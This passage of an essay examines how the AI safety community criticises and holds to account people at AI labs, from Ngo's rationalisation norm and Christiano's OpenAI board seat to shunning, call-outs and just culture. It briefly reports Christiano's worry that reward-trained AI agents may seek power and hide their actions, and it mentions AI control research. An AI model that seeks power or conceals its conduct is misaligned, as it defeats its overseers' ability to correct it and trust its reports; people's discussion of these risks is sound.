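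Charity also makes warnings difficult. In the older argument about organisations with money, a critic wanted to be able to say publicly that an opinion was false and that the process behind it was untrustworthy. The critic said that readers often took the second claim as an attempt to push someone out of the group, and that friends would suggest softer wording that they thought was equivalent but that left out the criticism. The other participant replied that nobody could yet say such things in public without many people hearing an attack, and added that the critic's own statements often looked like disguised attacks. The participant thought it quite likely that the critic had ordinary political motives and was in denial about them, which turned a discussion of how to question people's motives into an argument about the critic's own.

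A later LessWrong post, whose main example was the environmental group Greenpeace, led to an argument about whether the community should be readier to regard some organisations as enemies, and how much evidence accusers should need. A commenter thought that anyone writing something likely to make readers think worse of a real person or organisation should cite sources as a journalist would. The poster called this a selective demand for rigour that would leave the community with far too rosy a picture of other people. The poster preferred rules about manners, and wanted people to recognise more enemies while staying polite and professional towards them. The commenter replied that high standards improve criticism without making it less harsh, and that twice as much criticism of Greenpeace would have been acceptable if the poster had substantiated it.

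They also disagreed about whether LessWrong had supported OpenAI. The commenter linked to an old discussion of whether OpenAI was doing harm and described its leading answers as mixed. The author pointed out that the top answer encouraged people who took safety seriously to consider working there, and that the writer of the next answer was pleased that OpenAI was supporting Christiano's research. The author counted this as support, regardless of how people felt about the company. The commenter thought one could recommend a job at a company while believing that it did harm overall. Part of the disagreement was about whether "support" describes actions or attitudes, which more rigorous sourcing would not have settled.

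The author is right that a one-sided standard distorts the picture. Suppose a researcher has done ten admirable things and ten shabby ones, and people can document only four of each. If only criticism needs documents, readers will hear about ten good acts and four bad ones. People could correct this without accepting undocumented accusations, by asking for the same evidence when somebody vouches for a colleague's integrity. The community has often accepted a friend's word for that.

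### A presumption of rationalisation

Ngo's own remedy came out of an exchange about how to show that safety researchers had been rationalising. A commenter under *What just happened?* suggested that Ngo could show that any clear-headed person would have seen that the downsides outweighed the benefits. Alternatively, he could show that the arguments were so bad, or changed so much over time, that rationalisation explained them better than an honest attempt to think. The commenter wasn't convinced that Christiano's retrospective on RLHF met this second test.

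Ngo agreed that he couldn't do the first, so he proposed a norm instead. Under this norm, when people justify their work with counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate, others should treat this as rationalisation by default. The exception is a speaker who has shown enough integrity that others could be confident they would blow the whistle on an employer's bad behaviour or publicly criticise a boss's harmful research plan.

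Donations and personal sacrifices such as veganism wouldn't be enough to pass Ngo's test. He thinks effective altruists relied on them too much, and that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, showed that someone can be highly altruistic and have little integrity. But few people get a chance to pass the test, since a researcher with an honest boss has nobody to denounce. Ngo didn't pass it himself while he was at OpenAI.

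The commenter granted that counterfactuals are hard and that rationalisation is probably not rare, but saw no great alternative to people doing their honest best. A norm strict enough to keep rationalised work out, the commenter argued, would demand too much conformity and rule out too many strategies that might do good. Ngo replied that the alignment community had ossified, much as academic machine learning had in the 2010s. He said its members would concede each point about the dangers and then go back to what they were doing. He thought they had a duty to find an alternative or else "go sit on a beach somewhere". The commenter, who believed that the field's good work clearly outweighed its harm, thought that would make things worse.

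This reply doesn't really answer the objection. Whether a field has become stuck is a separate question from whether its members should presume each other insincere. A strict presumption of insincerity could also make a field more rigid, because people would have good reason to choose projects that their colleagues already trusted.

Another commenter worried that Ngo's remedy might be backwards, since people who can't trust their own reasoning should rely more on standard methods that others can check. Calvinists, who believed that sin had corrupted every human faculty, turned to systematic and literal readings of the Bible. The modern equivalent might be textbook economics and its calculations of marginal effects, which are close to the style of reasoning that Ngo blames.

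Ngo prefers to rely on integrity and shared principles, but people can bend those too. A commenter on Ngo's previous post pointed out that people who value integrity still disagree about whether it requires never lying or never leaving a false impression, and each could choose the version that suits them. Someone replied in defence of shared rules that they are hard to change once a community has formed around them. A person who judges only by consequences can present a convenient change of mind as a response to new evidence, but dropping a public rule is visible to others. This is a good argument for making commitments early, but it doesn't help much in judging people who never made any.

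A presumption is also easier to defend if rationalisation is common, but psychologists disagree about whether it is. Dahl and Waltzer (2020), in *Rationalization is rare, reasoning is pervasive*, argue that it is not, and note that ubiquitous rationalisation would undermine a basic premise of human discourse. They were responding to Cushman's *Rationalization is rational*, which defines rationalisation as inventing reasons for something one has already done out of habit, instinct or social norms. Cushman calls the invented reasons a "useful fiction" because they can bring out true beliefs that were implicit in the behaviour and so improve later reasoning. Another reply, *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), objects that rationalisation is unlikely to have this benefit in many important areas. AI strategy looks like one of them, since people rarely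 find out whether a guess about a counterfactual was right. None of these papers gives a rate of rationalisation for researchers at AI companies.

Ngo's norm is more plausible as a rule about arguments than as a verdict on people. He compares such reasoning to that of an investor who says the stock market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. People can refuse to give the investor money without deciding whether he is dishonest. Ngo says he wouldn't trust himself to reason well in such cases either. A community could agree to give little weight to anyone's claim that a capabilities project will help in some future scenario that is hard to check. That would avoid accusing honest people, and nobody would need to prove their integrity first.

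Ngo's norm would also apply to him. He recommends agent foundations, which is theoretical research on what goals and reasoning are. A commenter on his previous post argued that if this research succeeded, it would speed up capabilities too. Ngo answered that he had intuitions about why it would favour alignment much more than other work does, but admitted that he was still a long way from explaining them. Under his norm, others should discount that answer until he explains those intuitions.

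### Sincere disagreement and the critic's incentives

One commenter thought Ngo's account of motives explained less than he supposed, because people with different beliefs about AI will choose very different projects even without bias. For example, somebody who expects AI systems to do 90% of the work of alignment can accept much more acceleration, since more capable systems will help solve the problem later. Somebody who cares more about improving the future if humanity survives than about raising the odds of survival may also worry less about speed. The commenter still suspected heavy motivated reasoning at Anthropic.

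Sincere disagreement and motivated reasoning can lead to the same job application, but a person's history should help tell them apart. A sincere believer should have held the belief before it became convenient and should act on it even when it is inconvenient. If a researcher began to expect AI to solve alignment only after joining a company that was building it, bias becomes more likely, though the researcher may also have learned something there. In his most relevant reply, which was to someone else, Ngo said that the community had treated the words "I care about x-risk" as far too much evidence of what drove people's decisions. He is right that the words prove little, but sincere disagreement can also drive the decisions of someone who cares a great deal about x-risk.

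Other readers questioned the critics' own motives. One suggested that Ngo had probably gained more respect from his contrarian writing than he ever had at OpenAI, and might be following incentives of his own. Another thought that people building AI had clearly helped to reduce the risk, and found their stated motives believable for that reason. This reader was tempted to psychoanalyse those "so obsessed with getting more time".

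Ngo had made part of this concession himself. He told Kulveit that people should be more sceptical of him and his advice because he was recommending sacrifices while he had money and prestige that he owed to OpenAI. He also didn't claim much credit for leaving the company, since the main reason was that the team he worked with had broken up. He thought he deserved more for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, when he had less money and status. But the reader's point was about the rewards for criticism, which could still influence him despite his past sacrifices. That possibility is a reason to check his claims about other people's motives, but not to dismiss his documents.

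### Whether a motive claim can be refuted

A claim about someone's motives is worth little if any choice they made would confirm it. Christiano's career is a test case. Ngo gave Christiano and Irving only modest credit for leaving AI companies to work in government, on the grounds that they were exchanging one kind of power for another. A reader then pointed out that Christiano had left OpenAI to do theoretical research at the Alignment Research Center, had moved into government only later, and had recently cut back his government work to return to theory. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT for alignment reasons, left OpenAI for the same small group.

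A commenter pointed out that neither departure fits well with a wish to influence important decisions, but admitted that many more alignment researchers had stayed at AI companies or joined them.

Ngo said he might have phrased the point badly. He mainly meant that people want to work somewhere prestigious and well paid, and once there tend to do what their colleagues approve of. He added that the rewards of staying at such a company diminish after a few years, so departures were "not very inconsistent" with his model.

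This is a reasonable account of how careers go, but it makes the model harder to refute, because leaving a lab now fits it fairly well, as joining and staying already did. Ngo would need to specify how often researchers with each motive leave. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 5% of researchers driven by prestige eventually leave a leading lab for a small theory group, compared with 15% of those driven by the problem itself. If we start out thinking the two motives equally likely for a given researcher, leaving raises the probability of the better motive from 50% to 75%. Staying lowers it only to about 47%, because most people of both kinds stay. So we can learn a lot about someone's motives from their departure, but little about the motives of the many who stayed, and their staying is no evidence about Christiano's. If Ngo thinks the two percentages are nearly equal, departures are almost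 no evidence of motive, and he should say what would be.

Ngo's revised account suggests a better test: how people behave once they are inside an organisation. Someone who mostly wants colleagues' approval would be unlikely to keep opposing their favourite projects. Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed scaling up GPT-2 when he was at OpenAI. Notes or messages from the time that confirmed this would be evidence against the approval theory in his case. His public silence is evidence for the theory, but it is weaker, because someone who disagrees with colleagues in private can have many reasons to keep quiet in public.

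Motives other than prestige could also explain why people joined. One commenter thought that many AI safety researchers were simply more excited by AI than repelled by it. Another remembered that when Amodei was discovering machine learning, he stayed up late to code and said something like "wow, I think I could actually be really good at this!" This enjoyment might draw someone into a lab, or out of it to a theory group with more interesting problems. A critic can therefore show that a researcher's official reasons were incomplete without showing that the missing reason was ambition.

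Marks proposed a test of his own motives that he could fail. If he would be glad for every AI developer to read his research, he is probably not doing it mainly to put Anthropic ahead. He then volunteered that he had been publishing less lately, and that this might be a bad sign. Some of the work was too routine to write up, some would reveal details of how Anthropic trains its models, and some made the models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues about releasing it. Ngo expected these difficulties to be closely related to the problems with Marks's whole approach. They could make progress on this without agreeing about Marks's sincerity by counting how much work he had held back for each reason.

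## Holding a named person to account

Marks voluntarily suggested a test of his own motives. Most people named in a criticism don't volunteer anything, so the critic has to decide what to ask of them. A critic may only want readers to think differently of the person. Asking for an explanation demands more, and trying to make the person lose a job, an invitation or a friend demands much more.

### Three kinds of responsibility

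In *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two things people mean when they call someone responsible. An act is attributable to a person if it expresses what they value, so that others can reasonably think better or worse of them for it. Holding someone accountable means making a demand of them and treating them worse if they don't meet it. Watson thought accountability raises a question of fairness that merely judging someone doesn't, because it is unfair to penalise people who had no reasonable chance of avoiding the penalty.

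David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that this leaves something out. People are answerable for an act if others can sensibly ask them why they did it instead of something else. A treasurer who makes an excellent investment is answerable to the members for it, though nobody wants to penalise her. I can also think less of a timid colleague without having the right to make him explain himself.

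Ngo's writing on the field contains three kinds of accountability. His admission that he downvoted Shimi's post out of fear reflects on him, and he asks nobody to do anything about it. He asks for reasons when he complains that Karnofsky has published no retrospective. His proposal to presume that people are rationalising would impose a penalty, because colleagues would discount a researcher's arguments until the researcher had shown integrity.

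Much confusion comes from using the word "responsible" for different claims. "Christiano is responsible for RLHF" could mean that the work shows what he cared about, that he should explain it, or that he should lose standing over it. He could accept the first two and reject the last. Critics who don't specify which they mean can expect a defensive reply, since the person has the most to lose if they mean the last.

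It usually makes sense to ask a person for their reasons before penalising them. A good answer may remove the case for a penalty, and a refusal to answer may strengthen it. If the critic turns out to be wrong, the person has lost only the few hours spent answering.

### Cruxes, retrospectives and group statements

The mildest demand is Ngo's, that people publish their cruxes before anything has gone wrong and say when these change. Somebody joining a frontier lab might write, "I will leave if the company releases a model that outside testers have not examined." Other people can check whether that has happened, which they couldn't do with "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously", because a person who wants to stay will always find some sign of seriousness. The timing of a change also matters. A researcher who drops a condition a year before it becomes relevant may have learned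 something, but one who drops it in the week the company is about to trigger it should explain why.

In his 2019 essay *Integrity and Accountability Are Core Parts of Rationality*, Habryka explains why such commitments might improve people's thinking as well as their reputations. He describes integrity as acting in accordance with one's stated beliefs. He once thought power should go to people with good judgement, but came to believe that judgement depends heavily on incentives, so the same person can be accurate where mistakes have serious consequences and very inaccurate where they don't. He therefore advised people to choose carefully who holds them to account, and how many people do, because a large audience can check only simple principles, while a few well-informed people can follow a complicated argument.

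This advice is partly a reason not to do everything in public, since a small panel would understand a lab's decisions better than LessWrong does. But in a community this closely connected, a well-informed panel would probably consist of the person's friends, former colleagues and funders. Strangers can apply a published crux, although it is a cruder check.

A person can meet the same demand after the event by writing a retrospective, as Christiano did on RLHF. Ngo told Kulveit that honest retrospectives seemed good for almost anyone to write, even people his other advice might not suit.

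Ngo also thinks individuals should make these statements, because when a group makes one, no one person has to answer for it. Suppose five of a board's nine directors believed that a partnership would improve safety. The board can truthfully announce that it believed this, and if the partnership fails, any director can claim to have been one of the other four. But some decisions are collective, and a director writing alone may exaggerate or play down their own part. Judges have a workable solution, which is to publish the court's decision together with signed opinions from those who disagreed or who agreed for different reasons.

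Junior employees can't always sign their names safely. In 2018 Christiano proposed a way round this, which a commenter recalled under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post. A lab would mark the public statements it especially stood behind. Its employees could then anonymously add caveats or contradictions, which the lab would have to display next to the statement. This would make the lab answerable without exposing its staff, but only if the lab agreed to take part.

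### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds the models. Christiano would also attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but would recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal deals with the obvious conflict of interest, but it also takes an experienced evaluator away from the government's evaluations.

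Readers of Christiano's announcement on LessWrong tried to work out how much power he would have. One wrote that the foundation owns only 26% of the company's shares but appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time. Nine people, including Altman, sit on both boards. Christiano became the second person to sit only on the foundation's board, after the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

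Another reader quoted the agreement OpenAI made with California's attorney general as part of its 2025 restructuring, which lets the committee require safety measures and even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), from a group that has followed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. The most important, in its view, is that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. Sceptics in the LessWrong thread worried that the company might ignore its own rules. One added that most extinction risk comes from training models and running them internally, so the power to halt releases would come too late.

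Before his appointment, Christiano's influence on the field was informal, and he had never promised anyone to use it well. Someone had remarked in the discussion of Ngo's essay that AI safety and effective altruism no longer have a "boss". Christiano now holds an office with defined powers, so people can reasonably ask him how he uses them.

Christiano (2026) gave his reasons on 9 September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thought AI might soon automate AI research, perhaps in several months or perhaps in several years, and that algorithms might improve more within six months of full automation than they had in the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented. He also thought that companies' practice of training AI agents to get as much reward as they can might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible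 loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if the company "rises to the occasion". He asked readers not to treat his joining as endorsing or criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and to judge every AI company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

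The statement is unusually frank about why he took the job. It is much less useful for judging later whether he was right to take it, because it doesn't specify what he expects the committee to change or what would make him resign. Commenters asked whether he had grounds to think the committee would be a real check on the company, what would get done now that he had joined, and whether the non-profit could hire its own safety researchers. These would be good questions for a retrospective in a year or two.

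### Ngo's resignation and the case for inside influence

Ngo criticised Christiano's appointment on X and in the LessWrong thread, and said he was sad and disappointed. He also resigned his membership of Constellation, the research centre whose strategy he thinks Christiano has shaped more than anyone else has. He thought affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways". He considered the most important lesson of the past decade to be how AI companies had captured AI safety, and thought nobody could act on it without discussing those companies honestly. He interpreted Christiano's decision to join as a commitment not to discuss them honestly.

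The resignation was a kind of penalty, but it probably hurt Ngo more than Christiano, and it also fell partly on Constellation, which had not made the appointment. It also rested on Ngo's prediction that Christiano would stay silent about the companies. Later, in November, Christiano warned of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194*, an issue of his weekly newsletter. That warning doesn't test Ngo's prediction because it was about AI in general, though it does show that Christiano has not stopped talking about the danger.

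Readers also disagreed about Christiano's tone, which he said he had moderated because he was a director. One found it funny that he was softening his writing just after rogue AIs had made the front page of the *New York Times* and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Another thought the statement was stark by Christiano's standards because growing danger had affected his tone more than his board seat had.

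One commenter defended Christiano by arguing that some thoughtful people could advise governments and companies from within, accepting that they would say less in public, while others stayed independent and spoke honestly to everyone. Christiano had already given up much of his freedom to speak publicly when he joined the government, the commenter reasoned, so he might as well advise OpenAI too. Someone replied that it was crazy for anyone to have to choose between advising these institutions and speaking honestly in public, and crazier that everybody calmly accepted it.

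The division also works only if somebody fills the public role, and the same discussion turned up few candidates. A commenter who often wondered what Christiano would think of some development couldn't say whose posts to read instead. Geoffrey Irving came to mind, but he writes much less. An AI-generated list of alternatives contained nobody who was independent, wrote often and shared Christiano's approach.

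Whether inside influence works is harder to establish. Ngo thinks almost all the value of his and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI came from being forced to confront adversaries directly and improving at it. Neither had planned on that, and he believes most alignment researchers there became worse at such confrontation. Someone compared the two men to people who join an empire and leave with its invasion plans, and pointed out that most recruits just help the empire. These are employees' recollections, and a director on a committee that can halt a release is in a different position, though he too depends on what the company tells him.

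OpenAI later gave its critics a specific decision to question when it fired three outspoken safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. It inspected their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages. The three had warned inside the company about new designs that could make AI more capable and harder to understand. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and were not fired for raising concerns. The researchers said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

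Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a member of the Safety and Security Committee could find out. It would be fair to ask Christiano whether the committee looked into the firings and whether it was satisfied. Confidentiality might prevent a full answer, but he could still answer yes or no. People can ask this without presuming that he has done anything wrong, and it would test Ngo's prediction better than any argument about his character.

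### The non-disparagement agreement

Some critics had a more concrete worry about the non-disparagement agreements that departing OpenAI employees were signing in 2021, when Christiano left. The agreements forbade signatories even to reveal that they existed. After the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed this in 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed. The post invited anyone free of such obligations to say so publicly, so that readers could draw conclusions from who stayed silent. It singled out Christiano as a worrying case because he was by then at the government's AI Safety Institute.

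The question came up again under Christiano's 2026 announcement, and at least one commenter changed their mind twice. They thought technical work for OpenAI was unethical but called Christiano's role defensible, because they trusted him to leave and explain why if it went badly. Someone then pointed out that he had presumably signed the agreement in 2021 and had never mentioned it. The commenter agreed that this was evidence against his willingness to blow the whistle, which their defence depended on, and asked him directly.

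Christiano replied that he had never addressed the matter publicly, and gave a timeline and analysis of how it had happened. The commenter found this reply "pretty reasonable". Someone else asked whether he had also signed a lifelong promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff and investors, and whether he had held OpenAI shares that the company could have made worthless if he talked. He confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement but disagreed with the questioner's source about what it meant legally and in practice. He said he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still owned none.

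It matters that he had no shares, because OpenAI therefore lacked the most obvious way to punish him while he was a public official, but that doesn't excuse the whole delay. Until 2024 he could say that the agreement itself forbade him to mention it. Piper was confident that OpenAI had since released nearly everyone who signed after 2019, apart from people whose agreements bound both sides. If so, he could probably have answered the public question two years before he did.

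How serious this is depends on whether the agreement changed anything Christiano said. In the 2024 discussion, one commenter wanted evidence that it had influenced a specific statement before anyone called it a serious breach of trust. That standard is sensible for a penalty but too demanding for a request for information, because agreements of this kind mostly work by preventing statements, and nobody can cite a statement that was never made. Even without such evidence, critics could fairly ask him whether he had signed, and they got an answer by asking.

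### Shunning and stigma

Some critics think argument is no longer enough. In *Agrippa's Shortform*, a series of notes on the EA Forum, Agrippa asked why effective altruists treat people who work at OpenAI as normal when so many of them believe the work is about the worst thing a person could do. Agrippa thought that, sexual misconduct aside, working there should get a person excluded from the movement's social life if anything legal could.

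Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued more fully on LessWrong in 2025 that people judge other people, not just abstract forces such as competition. He said campaigners who claim that AI companies are gambling with everyone's children but won't condemn the people doing it will therefore seem not to believe their own warnings. He thought they held back because they saw those people as members of their own tribe, and often as friends or housemates. In his view, a decade of respectful argument and of taking jobs inside the companies had failed, so he wanted critics to call AI developers evil and ostracise them, including those who work on safety at the companies. He thought the developers could redeem themselves after some months of shame by blowing the whistle and joining the campaign.

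Kulveit's complaint that people get no credit for staying away from capabilities work suggests a less dramatic argument for stigma. If salaries and prestige draw researchers into the labs, disapproval might help keep them out. A commenter replying to Kulveit compared it to a tax on pollution and thought it more workable than rewarding restraint, which is harder to see and verify than a harmful act. Another reader suggested that researchers could document their restraint by publishing a coded fingerprint of a dangerous idea and revealing the idea once others had found it, but showing that the idea had been a good one would take a lot of work. A pollution tax also needs a measurement, and the first commenter admitted that nobody had yet put numbers on how much harm different people had done.

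Several people who agreed that the labs were doing something terrible still objected to Miller's plan. One was willing to call a person's work or a company's goal evil, but thought that calling the person evil made it harder for them to change their mind gradually. Miller answered that he meant to polarise people while there was still time for it to work. Another commenter, who had protested outside AI companies and supported some stigma, was afraid of being wrong, because calling someone evil tells others to distrust them and take away their power, and saying "oops" can't undo that. They asked Miller for a guide to keeping a firm moral line with friends at the labs without losing all of them.

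An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller wanted to stigmatise, also replied. The researcher took the risks seriously, had joined OpenAI for that reason, and was willing to talk to people who disagreed. But the thread had drifted into comparisons with Adolf Eichmann. The researcher had lost much of their extended family in the Holocaust and found these comparisons abhorrent. They also doubted that such tactics worked, and compared them to those of the animal rights group PETA. A critic replied that they respected only lab employees who accept that their mistakes could do historically unprecedented harm.

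Neither side had much evidence about whether stigma works. Miller mentioned the slave trade and tobacco, and his opponent mentioned PETA, but nobody measured the effects of stigma. The researcher's reaction shows that stigma can drive away someone who was listening, though a person under attack has an interest in saying that attacks don't work.

Stigma might also change who works at the labs, because it most affects people who care what the safety community thinks. Suppose a lab employs 100 safety-minded people and 900 others, and stigma leads 40 of the first group and 5 of the second to quit. The lab loses only 4.5% of its staff, but the safety-minded share falls from 10% to about 6%. Whether this is bad depends on what those 40 people were doing. If 36 of them were building more capable models, as Tom's estimate for Anthropic would suggest, their departure might slow the lab down until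 it replaced them. If most of them were the ones who insisted on testing, it might simply make the lab less careful. One commenter argued instead that the fewer safety-minded people want to work at OpenAI, the stronger the case for any one of them to take a job there.

Shunning also tends to burden the wrong people. A junior engineer may depend on effective altruists for friends, a room and the next job, whereas a chief executive can do without their invitations. Agrippa complained about people doing ordinary work at the labs, but excluded those who believe that safety research requires advancing capabilities. If the community followed that rule, it would shun a new engineer but spare Amodei, who has done far more to speed up AI, because he has always had a safety argument for doing so.

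A community can also stop helping people into the labs without shunning anyone who works there. In an EA Forum discussion of the career charity 80,000 Hours, a commenter accepted that some individuals could do good at OpenAI, but thought this took great skill and a lot of background knowledge. The commenter therefore thought the charity should stop steering people there through a job board, while still publishing articles to help them think the choice through. This change affects people who are still deciding, without punishing anyone for a past decision.

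### Holly Elmore's call-outs

Holly Elmore has gone furthest in naming individuals. She runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 episode of Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, she went through a long list of people. She called Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had recently joined Anthropic, a sellout, and said nobody serious about safety could work there. She accused Amanda Askell, who helped shape the character of Anthropic's Claude, of egocentrism and hubris. Her list also included Daniela Amodei, Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and Shapira himself, who is a member of her group.

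Elmore's reason is that she and the safety researchers at the labs no longer want the same thing. She wants elected governments to decide whether anyone builds superintelligence. She thinks people at Anthropic talk about reaching a new era safely without asking who will control it, and that some who own shares in the labs are hoping to win. So she doesn't trust anyone reluctant to pause first and restart later. Shapira shares much of her view but objected to her psychoanalysing people, and asked whether she was alienating allies for little benefit. He also credited her with a record of making it possible to discuss unwelcome opinions.

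These criticisms differ widely in quality. Carlsmith took a job, and he can defend that decision with reasons. Askell can do little about a charge of hubris except deny it. Mowshowitz doesn't work for a lab, and Elmore's complaint that his work amounts to regulatory capture is about how he writes and whom his writing helps. A norm against joining a frontier lab is at least clear, but once the accused include an independent newsletter writer, the field's best-known pessimist and a paying member of the critic's own campaign, it is hard for anyone to know how to comply.

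Ngo criticised the labs harshly, but he had earlier worried about this kind of activism. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* on the EA Forum, he argued that he and Elmore's side disagreed less about substance than about movement culture, since he too wanted AI to develop more slowly. One example was whether safety researchers should pay for ChatGPT, when their payments bring OpenAI a negligible amount of money. A defender of Elmore replied that he had not seen Elmore exaggerate the risks, and that arguing over details would do more good than gloomy predictions about the movement's culture.

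Elmore's own strategy may make call-outs less important. She has moved to Washington, and her group now puts less effort into protests outside AI companies and more into helping voters talk to their members of Congress, who are unlikely to care which philosophers have lost their standing on LessWrong.

### When public shaming is justified

In *Enforcing Social Norms* (2020), the political philosophers Paul Billingham and Tom Parr argue that public shaming can be justified because it upholds valuable norms that the law doesn't enforce, but that it often isn't justified in practice. They say it has to enforce a norm that deserves enforcement. It should also be proportionate and necessary, respect the person's privacy, avoid abuse and leave the person a way back into the community.

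The first problem with shaming people for working at a lab is that the community has never agreed that such work is wrong, and for years many of its members recommended it. Watson's point about fairness applies to a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2017 on respected colleagues' advice, because they had no reasonable chance to avoid a penalty that nobody had yet proposed. Someone joining in 2026 has had more warning. A narrower norm would be easier to defend, such as expecting people to keep their public commitments or announce that they are dropping them. This is another advantage of published cruxes, because a person who breaks one has failed to meet a standard they chose.

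Online criticism is hard to keep proportionate to the offence because the penalty is the combined effect of what everyone posts. If 500 people each post one mildly contemptuous sentence, none of them has done much, but the target has received 500 insults. A critic with a large following can foresee this and write more mildly than the offence alone would deserve.

Shaming someone is necessary only if nothing gentler would have worked. A direct question about the non-disparagement agreement got an answer that largely satisfied the person who asked, so shaming Christiano over it would have been unnecessary. Miller's plan does better than most at leaving people a way back, since he describes one. But he wants them to go through the worst shame and social ostracism of their lives first, and he would apply this to junior safety researchers as well as chief executives, which is very hard to call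 proportionate.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on the public Discord server of PauseAI, the campaign whose US branch Elmore founded.

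PauseAI responded that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People in AI safety were generally quick to condemn the attack. Many people outside the field were delighted, and some joked about the attack on Instagram under their full names. Within two days, police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly were not connected to the first suspect, and police released them while the investigation continued.

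None of this shows that criticism of Altman caused the attack. Altman would be famous even if no safety researcher had written about him, and the suspect's reported writings are about the danger of AI, which he could have read about without seeing any individual called out. Transformer suggests instead that the community raised an alarm before it had built a political movement broad enough to give frightened and angry people something useful to do. If so, more restraint in naming people would not have helped much.

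The list of addresses is still a reason for critics to be careful. They can't choose their readers, and a very few readers may be looking for a target. An executive can pay for guards, but a researcher on Elmore's list probably can't. Critics can discuss what someone decided at work without mentioning where they live, whom they live with or when they will be at home. Because so many colleagues in this community share houses, that will sometimes mean leaving out a relevant fact. PauseAI's statement also ruled out harassment. A campaign that condemns harassment while its leaders call people out by name has to decide, preferably in advance, at what point hundreds of supporters repeating a call-out becomes harassment.

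## Criticising a whole field

A campaign can avoid the risk of harassment by criticising the conditions people work under instead of the people. Safety experts in medicine and aviation have long recommended this, mostly because they think punishing whoever made a mistake does less to prevent the next one than changing whatever led to it.

### Errors and the conditions behind them

In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason contrasts two ways of explaining a medical accident. In the person approach, investigators look for the nurse or surgeon who was careless, and respond with discipline, retraining or shame. In the system approach, they assume that people make mistakes and try to find out why the safeguards didn't catch this one. Reason compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident usually happens only when the holes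 in many slices line up for a moment.

Reason separates active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is a mistake by someone in direct contact with the patient or the machine, like the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. A latent condition is a weakness that someone higher up introduced earlier, such as short staffing or an alarm nobody trusts. He compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many one swats, and latent conditions to the swamp where they breed, so he would rather drain the swamp. He adds that the best people often make the worst mistakes, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar mistakes in different people.

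A commenter under *What just happened?* described something close to a latent condition in AI safety. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had particular strategic reasons for working on "control", which means getting useful work out of an AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Many junior researchers then took up control without understanding those reasons, and the commenter thinks they more or less wasted their time. They were working on small grants or in short training programmes, where they were expected to start experiments by about the third day. The commenter would have given them six weeks to read and two weeks to write proposals that labs could use. Criticising the junior researchers would achieve little, because next year's intake would face the same deadline.

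The system approach doesn't excuse leaders, though. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers and top managers, and the founders and research leads whom Ngo names held such positions. They decided what a lab was for, and later employees worked within those decisions. Reason also observes that blaming individuals suits managers, because it separates a worker's mistake from the institution. A critic who followed him would spend far more time on Altman's and Amodei's decisions than on a junior engineer at OpenAI, and would ask what led to those decisions rather than what sort of people the two men are.

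### Just culture

Reason still saw a place for blame. He reports that investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance to be blameless, but not the other 10%. In what he calls a "just culture", people share an understanding of which acts deserve blame. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* (Kumah, 2025) gives a common version. An honest error calls for a better system. At-risk behaviour, such as a shortcut that has come to seem normal, calls for coaching. Reckless behaviour, in which someone consciously disregards a substantial risk, may deserve punishment. The response should depend on the behaviour and not just the outcome, but according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022), healthcare organisations most often base it on the harm done.

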